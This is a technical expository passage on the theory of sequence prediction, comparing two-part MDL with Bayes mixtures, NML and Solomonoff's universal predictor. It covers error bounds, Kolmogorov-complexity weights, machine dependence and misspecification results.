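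Relative entropy would not work as a measure for the static predictor. Suppose the class contains a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, with equal weights. After one toss of tails, MDL selects the second coin. The forecast then gives heads probability zero, so the expected log loss is infinite if the true coin is the fair one.

If the total error is finite, the forecasts converge with probability one. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves the stronger result that the selected model's probabilities for the whole future, not just the next symbol, approach the true ones. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the static bound to those two tasks, using squared Hellinger distance.

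The guarantee is weak for general losses. Poland and Hutter's regret bound for the static predictor contains the term 42/w_μ, which is 43,008 for 1,024 equally weighted models. This bound is useless in the earlier example, which had only 1,000 rounds and where the mixture's regret was at most 60.

### A run of 1,023 errors

The following model class shows that the factor 1/w_μ can actually occur. The true sequence is all ones. The class contains the true model and N − 1 rivals, where rival i predicts ones before round i and zeros from then on. All the weights are close to 1/N, but they decrease slightly with i, and the true model has the smallest.

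Before round t, the data have ruled out rivals 1 to t − 1. Rival t has the largest weight of the remaining models, so MDL selects it in the round when it first predicts a zero. With N = 1,024, static MDL is wrong in each of the first 1,023 rounds. The bound for deterministic sequences guarantees that the mixture makes at most 10 errors. The mixture makes only one, in round 1,023, when the last rival and the truth are the only models left.

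After 500 ones, for example, 524 models still fit the data, and 523 of them predict another one. The mixture adds up their weights and assigns a probability of about 523/524 to another one. MDL uses only the single best model, which in this case is the remaining model that does not predict a one. At that point the two-part code for the data is 6.93 nats long and the mixture's is 0.67. After 1,023 ones both are 6.93 nats, so the two methods compress the sequence equally well.

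Poland and Hutter's version has exactly equal weights and uses the rescaled dynamic predictor. The best descriptions of a next zero and a next one are then equally long, so the forecast stays at 1/2 for 1,023 rounds, and the total square error is 511.5. With equal weights, the static predictor's errors depend on how the forecaster breaks ties, and a forecaster who always favours the all-ones model makes no errors. The slight tilt in the weights removes this dependence on tie-breaking.

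### The gap among coins

Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, find the exponential gap even in a class made up only of coins, so it does not depend on rivals that predict perfectly for hundreds of rounds and then switch. The true coin is fair, the rivals have heads probabilities 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on, and all N coins have equal weight. The expected total squared error in the probability of heads alone is at least (N − 5)/84 for static MDL and at most ½ ln N for the mixture. These bounds are 12.1 and 3.5 for 1,024 coins, and 12,483 and 6.9 for about a million.

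A rough calculation gives the size of the total. After n tosses, the observed frequency of heads is typically off by about 1/(2√n). When n is near 4^k, this is about the distance between the k-th rival and the fair coin, so MDL selects that rival or a neighbour with a probability that does not shrink as k grows. The squared error is then of order 4^(−k) and stays that large for about 4^k rounds, so each rival adds a roughly constant amount to the total. The mixture does better because most of its weight is usually on coins even closer to fair by then.

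In practice this matters much less than the run of 1,023 errors. The last rivals affect the predictions only after about 4^1023 tosses, and at any given n the expected squared error is at most of order ln(1/w_μ)/n. Poland and Hutter regard such slowly fading errors as tolerable, unlike errors that stay large for about 1/w_μ rounds.

They also give conditions under which MDL's total error is of order ln(1/w_μ), like the mixture's. In the class above, coins extremely close to the truth have codes as short as any other coin's, and doubling the true coin's weight would not fix this. It helps to use a code in which any parameter within 2^(−k) of the true one, for large k, has a code length at least proportional to k. Binary fractions satisfy this if a fraction with k digits has a code length of at least k bits, since two different fractions of at most k digits are at least 2^(−k) apart. The constant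 in the theorem is huge, but in simulations with such a code the total error was at most half the true parameter's code length in bits. A small class also keeps the total error small, because the error is at most of order N + ln(1/w_μ).

### The index of resolvability

MDL had a good record as a method of estimation well before these results. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, bound both its rate of convergence and the redundancy of its code by a single quantity, the index of resolvability. For n independent observations from a distribution p, Barron and Cover define it as

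R_n(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)],

where L(q) is the code length of model q and D(p‖q) is the relative entropy per observation. The minimum is the best compromise between a simple model and an accurate one. If p is itself in the class, taking q = p shows that the index is at most ln(1/w_μ)/n, or 0.007 nats for 1,024 equally weighted models and n = 1,000. If p is not in the class, the index can still be small, provided that some simple q comes close.

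This bound applies to the error at one sample size, so it is consistent with MDL lacking a logarithmic bound on total error. Adding ln(1/w_μ)/t over rounds 1 to n gives about ln(1/w_μ) ln n, which has no finite limit. For the 1,024 coins, ln n is about 1,418 by the time the last rival matters, so the index would give a bound on total error of order 9,800, far more than 12.1. The theorem does not cover the all-ones class, because the rivals in that class change their predictions over time.

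The gap is also specific to countable classes. Poland and Hutter note in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that neither method has a finite bound for smooth families, and that with independent data and a reasonable prior, both total errors grow like ln n.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

The two-part code is wasteful because it reserves a codeword for x under every model and uses only the shortest. Rissanen's later work replaced it with a code built from the best fit to each sequence. Let θ̂(x) be the parameter that gives x the highest probability. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution is

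p(x) = ν_θ̂(x)(x)/C_n, where C_n = Σ_y ν_θ̂(y)(y) over all sequences y of length n.

The code length ln(1/p(x)) is the stochastic complexity of x. It exceeds the code length under the best-fitting parameter by ln C_n, whatever the sequence. Any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than p does, since both sum to one, and its excess on that sequence is then larger than ln C_n. NML thus has the smallest possible worst-case regret against the best-fitting parameter. For a smooth family with d parameters, that regret is approximately

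(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det J(θ) dθ.

For the coin at n = 1,000, the formula gives 3.68 nats (the exact sum gives 3.70), while the expected redundancy under Jeffreys' prior is 3.18 nats. The difference arises because the best-fitting coin fits the data better than the true coin by about half a nat on average. The same half nat separates Hutter's bound from the Clarke–Barron formula. For example, if a fair coin lands heads 516 times in 1,000, about one standard deviation above the mean, a coin with bias 0.516 fits the data better than the fair coin by 0.51 nats. NML's expected excess over the true coin is therefore also about 3.18 nats. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows more generally that NML, mixture and predictive codes all achieve the stochastic complexity up to terms that vanish as n grows.

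NML is a probability distribution over sequences, so the chain rule turns it into forecasts whose total log loss equals its code length. The same remedy works for two-part MDL. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) treats the two-part code as a special case of NML, with ϱ(x) in place of the maximum likelihood. The normalising sum is then at most 1, so dividing by it leaves a probability of at least w_μ μ(x), and the mixture's bound of ln(1/w_μ) applies to the resulting forecasts. For the all-ones class and n ≥ 1,023, each model produces a different sequence, so the normalised distribution equals the mixture. The 1,023 errors come from selecting a model afresh in every round, not from the code lengths.

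The remedy is less convenient than working with one model, because its forecasts require sums over all possible continuations and depend on the total number of rounds. For example, after one head, NML gives a second head a probability of 0.8 if there are two tosses in all but 0.795 if there are three, whereas Jeffreys' prior gives 0.75 in both cases. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, speed up the calculation by writing NML as a mixture of the models in which some weights may be negative. For many families with unbounded data, such as Gaussians with an unknown mean, C_n is infinite. Grünwald and Roos handle these by multiplying the likelihood by a "luckiness function", which favours some parameters much as a prior does but need not sum to one.

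In their survey, MDL assigns each family of distributions one universal distribution, whose code length is close to that of the family's best member, and compares families by those code lengths. It no longer means selecting a single distribution. NML, the two-part code, a Bayes mixture and the prequential code all qualify as universal. The prequential code predicts each symbol with an estimate from the earlier ones, and for the coin, the estimate (k + ½)/(n + 1) makes it identical to the Jeffreys mixture. Poland and Hutter's exponential gap therefore concerns two-part MDL with a new selection each round, and they say that "maximum a posteriori" would be a more precise name for their estimator. The older sense remains common in machine learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the two-part code as the most common form of MDL, while *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026)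 bases its analysis on both two-part and prequential codes.

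## All computable distributions: the bound with Kolmogorov complexity

A forecaster who cannot say which distributions are plausible can include in the mixture every distribution that a computer program can compute. There are only countably many programs, so the bound for countable classes applies, with Solomonoff's weights w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)).

The programs that define K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, are self-delimiting: each marks its own end, so together they form a prefix-free code. By the Kraft inequality, the weights then sum to at most 1, and the bound becomes

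D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ) = K(μ) ln 2.

If the shortest program for μ has length K(μ) = 100 bits, the total excess log loss is at most 69.3 nats over any number of rounds. (For two-part MDL with the same weights, the bound on square error is of order 1/w_μ, or about 10^30.) If μ produces a single sequence, such as the digits of π, a predictor that always guesses the most probable symbol makes at most K(μ) errors.

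### Solomonoff's mixture and Levin's enlargement

Solomonoff proposed several predictors in a 1964 paper (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). One is the mixture over all computable distributions. Another feeds random bits to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and defines the probability of x as the chance that the output starts with x. In 1978 Solomonoff proved the constant bound on total error.

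No program can compute the mixture over all computable distributions. Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963 with a diagonal argument. For any computable predictor, another program can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. That sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least ln 2 on it in every round, whereas the mixture's total loss on any computable sequence is finite. A program cannot even list the computable distributions, because no general test can determine whether a given program defines one.

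In work of 1970 and 1971, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, enlarged the class of computable distributions to one that a program can list. The larger class contains semimeasures, functions for which ν(x) may exceed the sum of ν(xa) over the next symbols a, so that some probability can be lost. They need only be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate ν(x) ever more closely from below but need not give a bound on the error. Each such semimeasure describes the output of some machine that reads random bits, and the missing probability is the chance that the machine stops writing. A program can list all these machines, and therefore all these semimeasures.

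A computer can also approximate the weights w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)) from below by running programs and raising a weight whenever it finds a shorter program for ν. The approximations to each term w_ν ν(x), and therefore to their sum, never decrease. The universal mixture ξ_U is thus lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it mixes over.

The forecasts of ξ_U are harder to compute than ξ_U itself. A forecast is the ratio ξ_U(xa)/ξ_U(x), and as the lower approximations to both terms rise, their ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter first proved that the forecasts are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a short argument. If they were, a program could write ones until the lower approximation to the probability of another one passed 1/2, then write a zero and start a new run of ones. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor would assign probability above 1/2 to the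 wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. A forecaster can still compute approximations that eventually settle, but cannot generally compute how far the current one is from the final value.

The proof of the bound holds despite the missing probability. Dominance comes from dropping non-negative terms, which doesn't require the weights to sum to one. The divergence in each round also stays non-negative, because lower forecasts only increase ln(μ/ξ_U). Rescaling the forecasts to sum to one raises all of them, which can only reduce the log loss. However, the true distribution μ must be proper. Hutter notes that his convergence and loss theorems fail in general if μ itself loses probability.

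### Why 2^(−K)?

Hutter argues that no other simple weighting gives a substantially better bound. Let v be any lower semicomputable weighting whose sum is at most 1. A program for v yields a code in which model ν takes about log₂(1/v_ν) bits, and the program followed by this codeword is a complete description of ν. Hence

K(ν) ≤ log₂(1/v_ν) + K(v) + constant.

Replacing the weights 2^(−K(ν)) by another weighting v can therefore lower the bound by at most K(v) ln 2 nats plus a constant. For example, a weighting could give probability 1/2 to a model of complexity 100 bits, which would cut its bound from 69.3 nats to 0.69, but the weighting would itself need a program of 99 bits, up to a constant. Hutter adds that, by a counting argument, on the order of K(μ) errors are unavoidable for most μ.

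He calls this "more of a bootstrap argument" for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Restricting the models to those a program can approximate, and the weightings to those with short programs, already uses the principle. Within those limits, though, the particular form 2^(−K) is derived rather than assumed.

Other priors also work. Since ξ_U is a member of its own class, a prior can put half its weight on ξ_U and spread the rest in any way, even mostly over very long programs. The new mixture is at least ½ξ_U on every sequence, so the bounds rise by at most ln 2. The definition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly allows any positive lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most one, including Solomonoff's.

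### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Many writers have suggested that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because the universal predictor assigns higher probability to simple continuations and also converges to the truth for every computable μ. According to Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, the predictor gives a continuation y of the history x a probability of roughly 2^(−K(y|x)), which is high when y has a short explanation given x.

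Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, rejects this inference. He relies on a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the predictors obtained by feeding random bits to universal machines are exactly the mixtures over Levin's class with lower semicomputable weights. Such a predictor's preference for short programs then amounts only to assuming a source in Levin's class. By the convergence theorem, this assumption leads to good predictions when it is true, but the same holds for every countable class. For example, a mixture over 1,024 very complicated models also satisfies D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ) if the true source μ is among them.

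His 2026 chapter adds that the random bits can come from sources other than a fair coin. Any computable input distribution yields the same set of predictors, provided it gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. With a different input distribution, a program's probability no longer depends only on its length, so the apparent preference for short programs comes partly from how one writes the mixture.

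Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. At most 1/ε models can have a weight of ε or more, so in any infinite class all but finitely many models must have weights below ε, and only finitely many programs are short. But this is a fact about priors and gives no reason to think that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg himself suggested a better reply in 2016, which treats computability as a limit on forecasters instead of on nature. On every sequence, whatever its source, the log loss of ξ_U exceeds that of any ν in the class by at most K(ν) ln 2. If the class contains every method that a person could use, then ξ_U does about as well as the best of them. By 2026 he no longer thought this reply succeeded. The forecasts of ξ_U are not even lower semicomputable, so ξ_U is not a method that a person could use, and Putnam's diagonal argument applies to any computable approximation of it. Larger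 classes do not help, because versions of the argument apply at every higher level of computability. The inequality still sets a standard for measuring real predictors, but it does not supply a predictor that meets that standard.

### The choice of machine

K(ν) depends on which universal machine runs the programs. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the machine changes K by at most the translator's length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the regret bound therefore changes only by a constant. But translators can be arbitrarily long, and one of 1,000 bits can add 693 nats, ten times the whole bound for a distribution of 100 bits. For any given finite sequence, some universal machine makes its complexity as low as one likes.

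Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. As a remedy, he suggests writing all existing scientific knowledge as a long string y and predicting the continuation of y followed by the data, or using weights 2^(−K(ν|y)), where programs receive y as input. Predictions from different reasonable machines should then differ much less. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine but eventually accepted the choice as a subjective piece of prior information. That seems right, since by the theorem of Wood and colleagues, choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior.

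Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a conflict between two common defences of the method. Defenders answer the worry that predictions depend on the choice of universal machine by saying that the predictions converge in the long run. They answer the worry about incomputability by saying that we can use computable approximations. But different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions, so defenders who rely on them can no longer use convergence to answer the first worry.

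### When the true distribution is not in the class

A large class makes it more plausible that μ belongs to M, but the assumption can still fail. The bound then degrades gradually. For any ν in M, dominance gives

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) = ln(μ(x)/ν(x)) + ln(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(μ(x)/ν(x)) + ln(1/w_ν).

Take expectations under μ, and choose the best ν:

D_n ≤ min over ν of [ln(1/w_ν) + D_n(μ‖ν)],

where D_n(μ‖ν) is the total excess log loss of model ν. This has the same form as Barron and Cover's index of resolvability, multiplied by n, but also covers dependent data. If some model stays within a total of c nats of the truth, the mixture stays within c + ln(1/w_ν).

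The guarantee concerns log loss, and the model with the lowest log loss may lead to poor decisions under other losses. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the class contains two models, with heads probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The first has an excess log loss of 0.045 nats per toss and the second 1.18, because the second is far too confident of heads. The mixture soon puts nearly all its weight on the first model, so it predicts tails and is wrong 60 per cent of the time, whereas predicting heads, as the second model does, would be wrong only 40 per cent of the time.

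Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, showed that the error rate can stay too high forever, even with a countable class. In an example of the kind they use, the task is to predict a yes-or-no label from infinitely many yes-or-no features. In 60 per cent of cases, the easy ones, every feature equals the label. In the other 40 per cent, the hard ones, the first feature equals the label with probability 3/4, and all the others are coin tosses. The first feature is therefore wrong in 10 per cent of all cases and each of the others in 20 per cent. Each model relies on one feature and assumes that the feature's error rate, possibly zero, is the same in all cases. The best single model by either measure uses the first feature.

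After n cases, about 0.4n of them hard, some useless features have matched the label every time by luck. The first of these appears at around position 2^(0.4n) in the list. If the prior weights fall slowly along the list, this feature takes little more than 0.4n bits to name, and it has no errors to encode. The first feature in the list takes very few bits to name, but its errors take 0.47n bits to encode. The lucky features therefore hold nearly all the posterior weight, and on the next hard case they are no better than a coin toss. The mixture's error rate stays near 20 per cent, twice that of the best model. Yet the log-loss guarantee still holds, because the mixture's log loss is about 0.4 bits per case, lower than the best model's 0.47.

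The trouble comes from assuming one error rate for all cases. If the class also contained a model with separate error rates for easy and hard cases, it would contain the true distribution, and the ordinary loss bounds would apply.

### Comparison with computable mixtures

The same inequality compares ξ_U with the mixtures of the earlier sections. Let ξ be a computable mixture, such as the uniform-prior mixture over coins. Then ξ is itself a member of the universal class, with weight 2^(−K(ξ)), so

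D_n(μ‖ξ_U) ≤ D_n(μ‖ξ) + K(ξ) ln 2,

up to a constant. Hutter points out that μ does not have to be computable here. A coin whose bias has infinitely many patternless digits lies outside the universal class, but ξ_U still learns to predict it at a cost of about ½ ln n plus a constant. The class contains coins with every rational bias, and some of them are as close to the true one as n tosses can distinguish.

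For a computable bias, ξ_U also has the advantage that its total excess loss always stays below K(μ) ln 2, while the uniform-prior mixture's grows without limit. In practice this advantage is negligible unless the program for μ is very short. If K(μ) = 100 bits, the bound is 69.3 nats, and the uniform-prior mixture's excess loss on a fair coin would reach it only near n = 10^61. A billion tosses a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10^27. For any realistic amount of data, the guarantee for ξ_U is therefore the displayed inequality, which is worse than the simple mixture's guarantee by K(ξ) ln 2.

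For most biases, the universal class gives little improvement, even in the limit. *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution* (Dębowski, 2009) compares codes with K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the data x. No computable code can be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant. The paper shows that, for any computable mixture P over a parametric family and almost every parameter under the prior, log₂(1/P(x)) is eventually below K(x) with probability one. A usable code must also state n, the length of x, which takes 17 bits for n = 1,000 in one standard code. The Bayesian code length therefore eventually exceeds K(x) by less than the number of bits used to encode n, plus one.

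Let x be the first n symbols. By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) is at most the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x of length n. By the Kraft inequality, these sums add up to at most 1 over all n, so with probability one the inequality K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) holds for only finitely many n. Any event with probability one under the mixture also has probability one under almost every member of the family.

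"Almost every" includes the incomputable biases, except for a set of prior probability zero. Under a uniform prior, the computable biases have probability zero, so the theorem is consistent with ξ_U having finite loss on them. "Eventually" may also mean very late. Dębowski proposes comparing codes by their catch-up time, the amount of data after which their lengths stay close to K(x), and conjectures that some codes have much shorter catch-up times than Bayesian codes.

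### Results that need the universal class

The bound K(μ) ln 2 is the general bound with particular weights, but some other results do depend on the universal class or its weights. One concerns errors still to come. For any countable class, the posterior weight of μ bounds the future divergence. For ξ_U, Hutter also reports a bound in terms of complexity. After data x of length n, the expected sum of the future squared Hellinger distances is at most

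(K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2

plus a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ with the help of x.

Suppose each symbol is a whole picture and the source always repeats the same one, which has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits. The total bound is about 693,000 nats. Once the forecaster has seen the picture, a program for μ only needs to repeat it, so the complexity bound on future loss is a small constant. The posterior-weight bound is similarly small, because ξ_U gives the picture a probability of only about 2^(−1,000,000). But computing it requires the value of ξ_U(x), whereas the complexity bound depends only on how much information the data contain about μ.

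The universal weights also change by at most a constant factor when we describe the models differently, because K(f(θ)) and K(θ) differ by at most a constant if f is an invertible function with a short program. A uniform density stops being uniform when we describe a coin by √θ instead of θ. Jeffreys' prior is invariant under that change but not under a regrouping of outcomes. If we record ravens as black, white or coloured instead of black or not black, Jeffreys' prior and the uniform prior both lower the probability that the first raven is black from 1/2 to 1/3. Hutter proves that regrouping also changes the universal weights by at most a constant factor. The constant depends on the choice of machine and the program for f, so this invariance is useful only when both are reasonable.

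He also claims that the universal class has an advantage in handling new theories. It contains every computable theory from the start, each with a weight that does not depend on when somebody thought of it. A theory constructed to fit known evidence has to contain that evidence, which makes its program longer and its weight smaller.

ξ_U can make odd predictions in single rounds. After n black ravens, it gives a non-black one probability 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is at most about 1/n, but it jumps when n is a simple number. For example, the probability is higher after 2^20 black ravens than after a typical number nearby. Hutter finds this strange but not absurd, and mentions the software problems that people expected on 1 January 2000. The probabilities have a finite sum over n, so large jumps cannot happen very often.

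### Arbitrary classes

The comparison with computable mixtures works because ξ_U includes its rivals as models. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, asks what a Bayesian can achieve with no such help. His class C may be any set of distributions, even an uncountable one without any structure, and the rival ρ may be any predictor at all. He proves that some mixture ν over countably many members of C satisfies

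D_n(μ‖ν) ≤ D_n(μ‖ρ) + 8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

for every μ in C and every n, with D_n in bits. At n = 1,000 the main extra term is about 80 bits.

For each n, Ryabko groups sequences by the ratio μ(x)/ρ(x). Within the group where the ratio is about R, he repeatedly picks the model from C that covers the most remaining probability under ρ. After k picks, the sequences that any one model could still add have total probability at most 1/k under ρ, and so at most about R/k under that model. About nR picks therefore cover nearly everything. The weights fall only slightly faster than 1/k, so a selected model has a weight of roughly 1/(nR). The selected model that covers x gives it a probability of about Rρ(x). Multiplying this by the weight cancels R, so the mixture gives x a probability of at least about ρ(x)/n. The remaining logarithmic terms come mainly from combining the mixtures for different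 n and different groups.

Ryabko also shows that for some class and some competing predictor, the extra loss of every Bayesian mixture over the class grows without bound, though perhaps extremely slowly. The theorem establishes that a good prior exists but gives no general method for finding it. It also requires the data to come from a member of C. For the setting where the data are arbitrary and the members of C are experts to compete with, Ryabko showed earlier that for some very large classes every Bayesian predictor has suboptimal average regret, even in the limit.
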